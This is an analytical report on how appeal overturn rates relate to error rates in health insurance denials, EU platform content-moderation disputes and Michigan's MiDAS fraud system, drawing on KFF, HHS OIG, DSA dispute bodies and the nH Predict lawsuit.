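Across Medicare Advantage, insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the prior authorisation denials that were appealed in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Prior authorisation is the insurer's approval of care before the patient receives it. The reversal rate on internal appeal was above 80% in every year that KFF examined.

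### The automatic outside review in Medicare Advantage

Peter Lund had four months to ask for a review by an outside doctor. If he had been in a Medicare Advantage plan, his insurer would have had to send his file to an outside reviewer without being asked. CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)* explains that an insurer that upholds any part of a denial on appeal must forward the case and its decision to a contractor that CMS hires. C2C Innovative Solutions took over this work from Maximus on 1 May 2026. The reviewer has 72 hours to rule on an urgent request, 30 days for other care the patient is still waiting for, and 60 days for a payment dispute like Lund's.

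Two groups of cases do not go to the outside reviewer automatically. If the insurer dismisses an appeal, for example because the patient filed too late, the patient has 65 days to ask the outside reviewer to look at the dismissal. Disputes between an insurer and the doctors and hospitals in its own network generally stay with the insurer as contract matters, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018). This helps explain why, between 2014 and 2016, the insurers in the report's sample upheld about 214,000 denials on appeal but the outside reviewer ruled on only about 116,000 cases.

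The outside reviewer seldom disagrees with the insurer. It received 165,000 appeals in 2022 and overturned the denial in 3.0% of them, down from 7.1% in 2016, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals for Denied Services or Treatments*. By service, the rate ranged from 1.7% for medical equipment such as wheelchairs to 6.3% for emergency room visits. The inspector general's figure for 2016 was higher, at 9.2%, but it left out appeals that the reviewer dismissed or that patients withdrew. The Commonwealth Fund's percentages seem to include those appeals, which would explain the difference. Counted the inspector general's way, the 2022 rate would also be above 3%, though probably still far below New York's.

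If external reviewers reverse 3% of cases in one system and 47% in another, they aren't necessarily applying different standards, because the rate also depends heavily on how many denials the insurer has already reversed on internal appeal. Suppose 100 patients appeal, and 60 of them deserve to win. Insurer A reverses 57 of those 60 denials itself and upholds the other 43. A perfectly accurate external reviewer then overturns 3 of the 43, or 7%. Insurer B reverses only 20 and upholds 80, and the same reviewer overturns 40 of the 80, or 50%. A looks better than B on the external reversal rate and worse on the internal one, although both wrongly denied the same 60 patients.

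Automatic forwarding widens the gap further. In New York, only patients who appeal again after two refusals reach the outside reviewer, and presumably they or their doctors think they have a case. In Medicare Advantage, the reviewer also gets appeals that nobody would have pursued. Many of these concern supplemental benefits such as dental and vision care, where the decision may depend more on the plan's terms than on medical judgment.

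Some Medicare Advantage patients can appeal to an outside body before the insurer reconsiders the decision. When an insurer plans to end a patient's nursing facility care, or a hospital plans to discharge the patient, the first appeal goes to a Quality Improvement Organisation, a group of doctors and other health professionals under contract to CMS. According to the 2018 report, these organisations ruled on about 260,000 appeals between 2014 and 2016 and overturned 26%. The outside reviewer that received cases after the insurers' own reconsideration overturned 10% in the same years. The disputes were of different kinds, so the order of review cannot explain the whole gap, but a lower rate after reconsideration is what one would expect if insurers had already conceded many of the strong cases.

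Like IROs, Medicare's outside reviewers must follow the coverage rules, which affects appeals against its separate drug plans. Vanderbilt Health reports that a contracted reviewer overturned more than a fifth of the cancer drug denials it reviewed. *Reasons for and Outcomes of Medicare Part D Appeals* reports that success at the independent stage stayed low from 2020 to 2025 for GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. By 2025, about half of the unsuccessful appeals were for uses that regulators had not approved, which Medicare's drug plans are generally not allowed to cover.

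### From 85 million denials to 5,881 external appeals

The best data on how few denials reach external review come from HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. Insurers there denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks in 2024, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials to the insurer, or about three in every thousand, and insurers upheld 66% of those appealed. At least 5,881 cases went on to external review, about one for every 14,500 denials.

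These are minimum counts because CMS hides any number below ten to protect privacy, which also prevented KFF from calculating an external overturn rate. The federal government publishes how many marketplace claims insurers refuse, but not how often outside reviewers overturn those refusals.

The 85 million denied claims also overstate how many people could have used external review. Only 5% of the stated reasons for in-network denials were lack of medical necessity. Another 25% were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or a missing detail, and 36% were "other". The total also includes claims that an insurer refused and then paid when the hospital filed a new one. If lack of medical necessity was the reason for 5% of the denied claims, that would be a little over 4 million, of which only about one in 700 reached external review. This estimate is rough, because one claim can have several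 reasons for denial and some other kinds of denial also qualify for review.

New York has a comparable gap between denials and external appeals. People's Action Institute counts more than 59 million denials a year in the state, or roughly one external appeal for every 6,000 denials, though again reviewers could not have considered many of those denials. Cost is one reason people and hospitals give up. *Variation in medical claim denials* cites an estimate that appealing cost providers about half of the revenue that insurers had denied them. A hospital facing such costs will sensibly pursue large claims and strong ones, so the overturn rate reflects the cases worth appealing rather than ordinary denials.

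Insurers on HealthCare.gov uphold most denials on internal appeal, whereas Medicare Advantage insurers reverse four in five appealed denials of prior authorisation. Part of the difference arises because the HealthCare.gov data cover only bills for care that patients have already received. Differences in external review may also contribute. When a marketplace insurer upholds a denial, the case goes to an outside reviewer only if the patient asks, and about 4% do. In Medicare Advantage, upheld denials normally go to the outside reviewer, so insurers have much more reason to reverse the ones they would lose there.

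### What the appeal records leave out

None of these records shows which denials involved AI. New York's overturn rate rose while insurers were adopting algorithmic tools, but many other things changed over the same period, which included a pandemic. To test whether software made denials worse, a researcher would need to compare appeals against software-assisted denials with appeals against other denials of the same treatment, preferably at the same insurer. Maryland's new reporting form would not allow that comparison because it leaves out appeals.

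As in Lund's case, a reversal may also rest on evidence that the insurer never had. Bruch acknowledged this possibility, although the New York researchers assumed for their analysis that a reversed denial had been wrong. Separating such cases from mistakes requires reading the files, as does estimating how many unappealed denials were wrong. The inspector general attempted that estimate in a 2022 audit of randomly chosen denials.

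Most American health insurance has no public case-by-case record of appeals. Lin's team used data from four states because only those four made them available, and called on the rest to do the same. Even if every state did, the records would be far from complete. KFF notes that state reporting laws do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. Such plans cover most insured Americans under 65.

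CMS's *Service Level Data Collection for Initial Determinations and Appeals* (2025) sets out a voluntary pilot for Medicare Advantage plans in 2026, and CMS expects to require all plans to report in 2027. Insurers will report every decision separately, with the treatment, diagnosis and reason for any refusal, and a case number will link each appeal to the original denial. Analysts could then calculate appeal and overturn rates for a single treatment at a single plan, which existing data rarely allow.

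The form asks whether a physician or another health professional reviewed the request, whether the plan applied its own coverage criteria, and whether an outside vendor took part "in any capacity". For initial decisions, it does not ask whether software recommended the denial. The vendor question is yes-or-no, so a denial from naviHealth would look the same as one from any other contractor.

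## Appeal records in European social media disputes

American appeal records rarely show whether software helped to refuse a claim. Its role is clearer on social media, where the large platforms rely on software to screen far more posts than their staff could read. Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users of these platforms take disputes to an outside reviewer, which makes it the closest working example of independent external review for heavily automated decisions. The first dispute settlement bodies began taking cases in 2024, and several have now published their results.

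Even in European social media disputes, the published figures do not separate mistakes made by software from those made by people. Appeals Centre Europe, the Dublin body that reports the most cases, sorts them by platform, policy and type of dispute, but not by whether software or a person made the original decision.

### How a dispute proceeds

Elise Maes, an invented example, sells pottery in Ghent through Instagram. Instagram suspends her account for breaking its rules on nudity, then rejects her internal complaint. The Digital Services Act forbids platforms to decide such complaints solely by automated means. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) includes a question to the European Commission about how it enforces this ban.

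Maes can now turn to a certified body. In *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*, Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) counted eleven such bodies in September 2026. All were free to users, with the platform paying whether it wins or loses. The Act permits a nominal fee, and Hungary's body charged about 10 euros until March 2026. The bodies hear different kinds of disputes. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026) opened in Ireland on 8 September and takes only disputes about illegal content. Appeals Centre Europe instead judges whether platforms followed their own rules, and does not take cases about impersonation, hacked accounts or copyright.

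If Maes chooses the Appeals Centre, she fills in a short form. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), staff check that the dispute is within scope and then ask the platform for the material, which in a suspension case is the last post that allegedly broke the rules. Meta, which owns Instagram, has 30 days to send it. A reviewer then decides whether Meta's action was consistent with its policies, taking human rights into account, and sends the ruling to both sides. The reviewer looks at the post afresh but cannot replace Meta's rules with better ones, just as an American IRO cannot change the terms of a health plan.

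Article 21 gives a body 90 days to rule. *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper from the ODS Network, the bodies' joint association, explains that a body may take up to 90 more days for highly complex disputes. The Appeals Centre took 65 days on average.

The ruling does not bind Meta. Article 21 of the Act requires a platform to "engage, in good faith" with the body "with a view to resolving the dispute" (quoted in Hughes 2026, *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*). If Meta never sends the post, the centre may issue a default decision in Maes's favour. Default decisions are much weaker here than in American health insurance, where a plan that loses by default must pay. Maes would win, but her account would stay closed unless Meta chose to reopen it.

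### A year of rulings at Appeals Centre Europe

Between April 2025 and March 2026 the Appeals Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It had ruled on more than 10,200 of these by the end of March. Where it reviewed the content, it overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 cases (59%) and upheld it in 1,193. In the other 7,378 cases the platform did not supply the content, so the centre made default decisions for the user.

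Adding the defaults to the overturned cases gives 9,092 rulings for users out of 10,285, or 88%. This is a user's chance of receiving a favourable ruling. The 59% figure is the better measure of how often an outside reviewer disagreed with the platform, because nobody examines the post in a default case.

The two rates diverge most for suspended accounts, as the centre's figures for the three main types of dispute show:

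| Type of dispute | Eligible disputes | Decided after review | Overturned after review | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform suspended the user's account | more than 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |
| The platform removed the user's post | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| The platform left up a post that the user had reported | nearly 5,000 | more than 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 |
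| All disputes, including a few about pages and groups | 12,400 | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

The centre does not publish the number of defaults in suspension cases. The 5,000 in the table is roughly the total minus the other two types.

Defaults made up about a third of rulings on posts left up, two-thirds of those on removed posts and nearly all of those on suspensions. Part of the reason is that if the platform doesn't respond, the reviewer can still rule on a post left up by following the link the user supplied. Only the platform can see a removed post or a suspended account, so users who have lost a post or account depend most on the platform's cooperation.

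Posts left up therefore account for nearly three-quarters of the reviewed cases and largely determine the 59% figure. Many of those complaints came from campaigners rather than individual users. Three organisations that monitor hate speech, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes, over a third of the total, and won 68% of them. Such groups know the platforms' rules and choose which posts to dispute, partly to build evidence of patterns in moderation, so their success rate is a poor guide to the share of all reported posts that platforms judge wrongly.

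The people most like Lund are those who challenged action against their own posts or accounts. In their cases, the Appeals Centre's breakdown by platform shows about 350 decisions overturned and 370 upheld after review, so users won slightly less than half the time. New York's reviewers overturned insurers at a similar rate, 47%, but this is probably a coincidence because the disputes and the routes to review have little in common.

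Results varied by rule. Reviewers overturned 70% of decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech, but only 31% for posts reported as misinformation. They disagreed with 65% of removals under rules on restricted goods and 48% of removals for nudity. Using these rates to find faulty software would require knowing which rules the platforms enforce automatically.

### Why suspension cases fail

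By March 2026, the Appeals Centre had received more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, its largest category, and more than 5,000 were within its scope. More than 4,600 of these involved Meta, which supplied the content in fewer than 100 cases, about one in fifty.

The process can work when the platform supplies the material. In March 2025 a user in Romania challenged TikTok's suspension of an account for hate speech. TikTok sent the post in May, and the reviewers found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group. They recommended restoring the post and removing the "strike", the mark against the account, and TikTok told the centre that it had done so. In a Dutch case TikTok sent a post that praised throwing a brick into someone's flat, and the centre upheld the suspension.

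Platforms sometimes tell the centre that they cannot find the content, even when the user has supplied the details the platforms agreed were sufficient. Sometimes they send something else, such as the text of the user's profile. In other cases they do not send the content, arguing that there is no dispute for an outside body to hear.

That argument depends on the wording of Article 20, which lets users contest decisions made because information they provided was illegal or broke the platform's terms. Platforms answer many requests by saying that they acted on the user's behaviour, not on anything the user posted. The ODS Network accepts this distinction in some cases, such as running several accounts to inflate engagement, sending phishing messages or logging in from blocked devices. It objects when platforms classify as behaviour repeated rule-breaking posts or impersonation, which a user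 commits through a profile name, pictures and posts. The bodies' paper reproduces refusals that name no post, specific rule or evidence, and estimates that the argument has excluded thousands of cases.

The platforms' reading of the law has some force, since the Act could have covered every account closure and does not. But only the platform knows why it closed an account, and an outside reviewer cannot tell from a standard letter whether the account was a phishing operation or a business like Maes's pottery shop. The default decisions probably include both kinds of account, so the 5,000 defaults do not show how many accounts the platforms closed wrongly.

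The 35% overturn rate for suspensions is no more reliable as an estimate. It is based on the few cases in which the platform sent the post, and platforms may find it easier to send posts that are obvious violations. The centre also asks for only the last post, although accounts are often suspended after several strikes, so its review would miss a mistake in an earlier strike. The ODS Network holds that users are entitled to a review of every post that led to a strike.

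The platforms' other main objection is based on privacy law. In its first reporting period, from November 2024 to August 2025, the Appeals Centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube because YouTube sent it nothing. A YouTube spokesperson said the centre "has not put in place the privacy safeguards necessary" for sharing users' data, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025). The two sides have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has sent its first content. The agreement suggests that the obstacle was negotiable, but it doesn't show whether YouTube or the centre was responsible for the delay. YouTube still maintains that comments under its videos fall outside the Act.

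Platforms and dispute bodies still disagree about what personal data the GDPR allows platforms to share and keep. To judge a reported comment, a reviewer may need to see the surrounding thread and the video it was posted under, which contain other people's personal data. Platforms doubt that the GDPR lets them share this material. The ODS Network argues that the duty to cooperate in good faith provides the legal basis, and has asked regulators to confirm this. Platforms also say the GDPR requires them to delete account data after six months. The dispute bodies reply that strikes often count against a user for longer than that, so platforms must be keeping some record.

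### User Rights and the smaller bodies

User Rights, based in Berlin, also rules against the platforms most of the time. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compiles the 2025 reports of five bodies. User Rights found the platform's original decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded, and in 72.1% of those where it carried out a substantive legal review.

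Missing material again explains much of the gap. Where User Rights expected the platform to supply the restricted content, it based 66% of its rulings on missing information, and nearly all of those favoured the complainant. The Berlin and Dublin bodies report similar overall rates, 84% and 88%, but these fall to 72% and 59% once the defaults are excluded. The two bodies may apply different standards or receive different cases, and a fair comparison would require them to review the same posts.

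Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their three co-authors work for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice. Hughes, who presents the Appeals Centre's results as evidence of growing demand, is its chief executive. The bodies earn fees from the disputes they handle, so they have an interest in showing that platforms make many mistakes and that users need them. On the other side, Sullivan and colleagues work with a group of platforms through the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry association, and argue that the fee arrangements reward the number of cases over their quality. These interests are a reason to rely on the counts more than on the commentary, and to prefer counts that the other side has also reported, though they don't make the figures wrong.

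User Rights received 8,749 cases and declared 4,281 inadmissible, about half of those because they fell outside Article 21. Users evidently find it hard to tell which disputes qualify. Hungary's body, for example, turned away people who had lost their accounts after being hacked, because it could not identify a separate platform decision to review.

User Rights also invites the platform to reconsider its decision before anyone rules on the complaint. Eder and colleagues report that this produced a correction in 35.8% of completed cases. It resolved more than half of the cases at one platform and about 2% at another. The Central European Appeals Hub in Slovakia used the same approach and recorded corrections in 16 of its 165 concluded proceedings. Like Medicare Advantage insurers' reversals on internal appeal, these early corrections help the user quickly but leave the outside reviewer with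 the cases that the platform chose to contest.

### Whether platforms carry out the rulings

When a review body cannot enforce its decisions, its overturn rate is a poor measure of what happens to users. User Rights measures this in two ways. The first is how often the platform ultimately handled the content as User Rights recommended, which was 64.9% overall, but close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta.

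This measure counts early corrections and cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so that nothing needed to change, as well as rulings that the platform carried out. The second measure counts only cases in which complainants got what they wanted, which happened in 69% of TikTok cases, 53% of LinkedIn cases and fewer than 7% of Meta cases. The drop from 90% to 69% at TikTok therefore mostly reflects cases that users lost. At Meta, hardly any complainants succeeded by either measure.

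The Appeals Centre cannot calculate comparable rates because platforms do not consistently tell it what they did with its rulings. It sent Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube more than 1,000 rulings on disputes from the three hate speech organisations, but learned of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. The platforms rejected the others or did not reply.

In December 2025 a Czech photographer challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in which the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules required. The centre recommended restoring the photograph for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026. The same month a media charity complained about a TikTok video that used AI to make a newsreader appear to say false things about the war in Ukraine. The centre ruled that the video broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content, but it was still online in mid-April.

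TikTok's record at User Rights is hard to reconcile with its silence towards the Appeals Centre. The type of case may explain the difference. Restoring a user's own post is easy for a platform, whereas removing a reported post means acting against someone else, who can then complain. The published figures do not separate compliance by type of case, so this explanation is a guess.

Lawmakers made the rulings non-binding. Sullivan and colleagues attribute this to fears that binding rulings would in effect privatise the courts. The ODS Network accepts that platforms may refuse to follow a ruling, but argues that good faith requires them to reply to each one and to carry it out unless they have a compelling reason specific to the case, such as a clear error. Disagreeing with the ruling would not be enough. Regulators have not adopted this reading, which would make the rulings almost binding.

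*Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study that the European Commission published on 13 November 2026, concluded that the system is operating but that its effectiveness depends on better cooperation and clearer law. It identified the implementation of rulings as one of five problem areas, alongside eligibility, the exchange of case information, fees and the way platforms tell users about the bodies. The study did not assess whether any platform had broken the Act. On 4 December, the Commission opened a call for evidence for a wider evaluation of the Act that will also cover out-of-court disputes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

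### The internal complaints behind the external disputes

Outside bodies receive only a tiny fraction of the disputes users raise. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the figures that very large platforms must publish in a common format, covering July to December 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million internal complaints, about 246,000 a day, and fully or partly reversed 39.1% of the contested decisions. In the same period, users submitted 14,989 disputes to outside bodies, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints decided.

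The contrast with American health insurance is greater when only the complaints that users lost are counted. Platforms rejected about 27.6 million complaints, some 1,800 for each outside dispute. On HealthCare.gov, about one in 25 upheld denials went to external review. Most users have good reason to drop the matter, since a deleted comment matters less than a hospital bill. The true rate of escalation on platforms is lower still, because some outside disputes never went through the internal complaint system, which the Act does not require.

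Internal reversal rates differ widely between services:

| Service | Internal complaints, July to December 2025 | Reversed by the platform |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

A seller whose listing is removed from SHEIN can often prove that the product is legitimate, while someone appealing a YouTube removal may be arguing about how to interpret a rule. The services also define complaints differently. YouTube's 9.6% reversal rate could mean that it makes fewer mistakes than TikTok or that it is less willing to admit them, and its own reports don't contain enough information to tell which. Google Search recorded another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose any outcomes.

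At the outside bodies, platforms lost 6,641 of the 7,770 disputes decided in those six months, or 85.5%. Maynard suggests that stronger cases may survive to this stage, or that platforms may be too lenient when they review their own decisions. Default decisions are a third possible cause, and probably the largest. The 85.5% is almost the same as the rates at the Appeals Centre and User Rights with defaults included. This match is reassuring because it implies that the bodies have not inflated their headline figures, since the platforms report nearly the same number against themselves. But the 85.5% is not comparable with the platforms' own 39.1% as a measure of mistakes, because the 39.1% comes from reviews of posts and the 85.5% probably comes mostly from penalties for not sending them.

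The Act lets platforms suspend people who repeatedly file "manifestly unfounded" complaints. Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in the half-year, of which YouTube imposed 1.52 million. Many may have been deserved, but the figures do not show how many of the suspended users had also filed valid complaints.

Many other users never learn that an outside body exists. The Act requires platforms to mention the option when they notify users of a decision, when they answer a complaint and on a page of their website. The ODS Network describes one platform that, after an internal review, shows only a link labelled "Information for people in the EU". The link leads to a notice saying that users may be able to refer the decision to a certified body. HateAid (2025), a German group that supports victims of online abuse, found that platforms sent incomplete feedback, omitted reference numbers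 and in some cases had no internal complaint procedure. Without a reference number, a user who finds an outside body may be unable to tell it which decision to review.

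## Appeal results compared with audits of decisions

Appeal records cover only the decisions that somebody contested. To find out how often an organisation decides wrongly, someone has to check all of its decisions or a random sample, including those that people accepted, gave up on or never heard about. Federal auditors did this for Medicare Advantage denials, and Michigan did it for fraud accusations made by a computer.

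### Two different probabilities

For an adverse decision, the error rate and the overturn rate are these two probabilities, with a vertical bar standing for "given":

error rate = P(wrong)

overturn rate = P(reversed | appealed)

Suppose that reviewers never make mistakes, so that they reverse every wrong denial they see and no others. Bayes' rule then connects the two:

overturn rate = error rate × P(appealed | wrong) ÷ P(appealed)

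If people appealed wrong denials as often as denials in general, the overturn rate would match the error rate. But people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. An insurer might issue 1,000 denials, 100 of them wrong. If patients appeal 20 of the wrong denials and 5 of the correct ones, and the reviewers reverse 20 of the 25, the overturn rate is 80% even though the error rate is 10%. A second insurer could get 400 of its 1,000 denials wrong and have the same 80% overturn rate if it received the same 25 appeals.

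Real reviewers make mistakes, and they may see evidence that the first decision-maker lacked, as Peter Lund's did. Let *q* be the share of appealed denials that were wrong, *s* the share of those that the reviewer reverses, and *f* the share of correct denials that the reviewer reverses anyway. Then:

overturn rate = *s* × *q* + *f* × (1 − *q*)

If the reviewers in the example also reversed 30% of the correct denials they saw, the overturn rate would rise from 80% to 86% with no change in the insurer's decisions.

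### Which disputes reach a ruling

George Priest and Benjamin Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, worked out how selection affects the results of lawsuits. In their model, each side estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning. The two sides go to trial only if the plaintiff is sufficiently more optimistic than the defendant:

plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate > (C − S) ÷ J

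J is the amount at stake, C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial and S is their combined cost of settling. If J is $10,000, C is $4,000 and S is $1,000, the estimates must differ by more than 0.30 for the case to go to trial. When the facts plainly favour one side, both estimates are close to 0 or close to 1, so the parties settle. Trials therefore consist mostly of close cases. If both sides have the same amount at stake and judge their chances about equally well, plaintiffs win roughly half of these trials, whether most of the original claims were good or bad. A party with more to lose than its opponent settles its weak cases and takes only the strong ones to trial, which shifts the win rate in its favour.

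New York's external overturn rate of 47% fits this prediction, as does the near-even split in Appeals Centre Europe's reviews of action against users' own posts, but the fit may be accidental. Insurers and platforms don't bargain with the people they refuse, and few patients can estimate their odds as a trial lawyer would. First appeals in Medicare Advantage, where insurers reverse three-quarters or more of the denials, are more like the settlement stage, since the insurer can still concede. Even so, as in the model, a win rate near 50% is compatible with almost any error rate among the original decisions.

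### The inspector general's random sample

*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) audited denials by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, which together covered nearly 80% of the programme's members. The insurers listed every denial they issued from 1 to 7 June 2019. From about 283,000 denials, the auditors drew a random sample of 250 refusals to authorise care in advance and 250 refusals to pay for care already given. They removed 70 ineligible cases, such as duplicate claims and requests for extra benefits that ordinary Medicare does not offer, leaving 247 refusals to authorise and 183 refusals to pay.

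Billing specialists compared each file with the rule the insurer had cited. In 162 cases that depended on medical need, a doctor also read the records. If that doctor thought the care was necessary, or was unsure, a panel of three doctors discussed the case, and the auditors counted the care as necessary only if all three agreed. If the first doctor agreed with the insurer, the review normally ended there. This procedure probably makes the estimates a little low.

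The auditors estimated that 13.3% of the prior authorisation denials (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%) were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules, and that 18.1% of the payment denials (11.7% to 26.8%) were for claims that met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's own billing rules. The intervals are wide because the sample was small. Even so, most denials were correct by the auditors' standard, while insurers were reversing about three-quarters of the denials that people appealed.

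Many of the wrong refusals came from the insurers' own clinical criteria. One insurer refused an MRI to a 69-year-old whose hand still hurt five months after a fall, because the patient had not first had an X-ray. Medicare has no such requirement, and the doctors on the panel pointed out that an X-ray might miss damage to ligaments and muscles. Another insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because it had supplied a cane within the past five years. Software could apply either rule correctly and still refuse care that Medicare covers.

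Staff mistakes or badly programmed systems caused most of the wrong payment denials. In one case, an insurer's system selected the wrong tax number for a physiotherapy provider and so treated the provider as outside the network. The insurer discovered the fault only after the auditors asked for the file. It paid the $108 claim, reported that the fault might have affected 163 other payment requests, and said it was working on a fix. A reviewer deciding a single appeal would have had no reason to look for the other requests.

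In the case files, insurers usually defended their refusals by citing their clinical criteria or missing documents. The defence based on clinical criteria has some legal force. CMS officials told the auditors that insurers may add criteria that are based on evidence and do not contradict Medicare's rules, and the auditors conceded that they could not tell which of the denials CMS would consider improper. The defence based on missing documents, which AHIP also raised against the 2026 reports, was weaker in these files. In several cases the insurer already had the records it had asked for, or did not need them. One insurer refused Botox injections for incontinence because it said it lacked records of the patient's previous use of the drug, but the original request had included them.

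### How many wrong denials appeals correct

If the 13% is right, appeal and overturn rates together give a rough estimate of how many wrong denials people manage to reverse:

share of wrong denials corrected = appeal rate × overturn rate ÷ error rate

Of every 1,000 denials, 130 are wrong. According to HHS OIG, patients and providers appealed about 1% of denials between 2014 and 2016, and insurers overturned 75% of those. That is 10 appeals and 7.5 reversals per 1,000 denials, so appeals corrected about 6% of the wrong denials. In 2024, according to KFF, 11.5% of prior authorisation denials were appealed, and insurers overturned 80.7% of those. That is 115 appeals and 93 reversals per 1,000 denials, so appeals corrected about 71% of the wrong denials. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the higher appeal rate, because the overturn rate was similar in both periods.

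This calculation assumes that the 13% holds in every year, that the categories match, and that every reversal corrects an error, and any of these assumptions could be wrong.

The 13% error rate comes from one week in 2019. It may have fallen since January 2024, when CMS began limiting insurers' use of their own criteria to cases where Medicare's are not fully established. The auditors' sampling margin runs from 8.9% to 19.3%. If the rate in 2024 was 19.3% and every reversal corrected an error, appeals corrected 48% of wrong denials. If it was 8.9%, there were 93 reversals but only 89 wrong denials per 1,000 denials, so at least four of those reversals did not correct an error.

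The 1% appeal rate and the 2024 figures also cover different kinds of denial. The 1% rate covers payment and prior authorisation denials together, most of them payment denials, whereas the 2024 figures cover prior authorisation only. The 2018 prior authorisation figures allow a better comparison. Insurers denied 1.5 million requests that year and reversed 86,193 of those denials on appeal, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. That is 57 reversals per 1,000 denials, or 44% of the wrong denials on the same assumptions. The rise from 44% to 71% is still large, but much smaller than the apparent rise from 6% to 71%.

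The last assumption makes appeals look more effective than they are, because some reversals were based on documents that arrived after the denial, as HHS OIG's 2018 report notes. The 2022 audit allows a direct check, because the auditors recorded which wrong denials the insurers reversed within three months. These reversed denials made up 2.8% of all prior authorisation denials, or about one in five of the wrong ones.

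| Prior authorisation unless stated | Reversals per 1,000 denials | Share of wrong denials corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–16, payment denials included | 7.5 | 6% |
| 2018 | 57 | 44% |
| 2024 | 93 | 71% |
| June 2019, measured by the auditors | 28, counting wrong denials only | 21% |

If 57 of every 1,000 denials were reversed but only 28 (2.8%) were both wrong and reversed, about half of all reversals corrected an error. Applying that proportion to 2024 would reduce the 71% to about 35%. However, the auditors' range for the 2.8% is 1.4% to 5.7%, and at the upper end nearly every reversal would have corrected an error. Some corrections may also have come after the three months.

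In the sample, the insurer reversed every wrong prior authorisation denial that patients or their doctors appealed. There were few such cases, but they suggest that wrong denials went uncorrected mainly because nobody appealed them.

Most corrections of payment denials never appear in the appeal counts, so an estimate based only on appeals would miss them. In 2018, insurers overturned 258,524 of 56.2 million payment denials on appeal, less than 0.5%. Yet the auditors estimated that 6.3% of payment denials were wrong and were reversed within three months, and that these were about a third of all wrong payment denials. Hospitals and doctors probably obtained many of these corrections through informal disputes, and insurers found some of the errors themselves.

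### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Medicare Advantage has a high overturn rate on appeal but a fairly low error rate. Michigan's experience shows that an automated system can make a huge number of mistakes, few of which reach a reviewer.

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment insurance agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to detect fraud. It compared what claimants had reported with employers' records and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. In some cases it spread a worker's earnings for a quarter evenly over the weeks, so a person who had earned wages for six weeks and then lost the job appeared to have been working while claiming benefits. The system sent questions to online accounts that many former claimants no longer checked. If a claimant didn't answer in time, it could decide the claim was fraudulent without any staff reviewing the case. The state then demanded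 the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

The agency stopped making fully automated findings in August 2015 and later re-examined the old ones, whether or not the claimant had appealed. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, Robert Charette's 2018 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that 85% of the 40,195 findings the system had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had some part. An earlier re-check of about 22,000 automated findings had put the error rate at 93%.

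The gap between 85% and 44% does not measure how much human involvement helped, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases. Claimants who were cleared may also still have been overpaid by honest mistake. But the re-check avoids the selection problem, because it did not depend on who had complained. Many claimants learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, after the 30 days for an appeal had passed, so an appeal record from those years would have left most of them out. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action over the system.

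### The claim that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time

The best-known error rate for an AI system in health insurance comes from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth. The families of two members who had died filed it in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023, and other patients joined in an amended complaint in April 2024. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of six million earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will need care and set a target discharge date. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth told staff to keep nursing facility stays within 1% of the estimate, and that it knew the model had "a 90% error rate".

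The complaint derives the 90% from appeals. It alleges "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for facts they cannot yet prove, that insurers' internal reviewers or federal administrative law judges reverse more than 90% of appealed denials, and it treats this figure as the model's error rate. It also alleges that people appeal roughly 0.2% of denials. On these numbers, 1,000 denials lead to 2 appeals and about 1.8 reversals. Whether the other 998 denials were correct is unknown, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to almost 100%.

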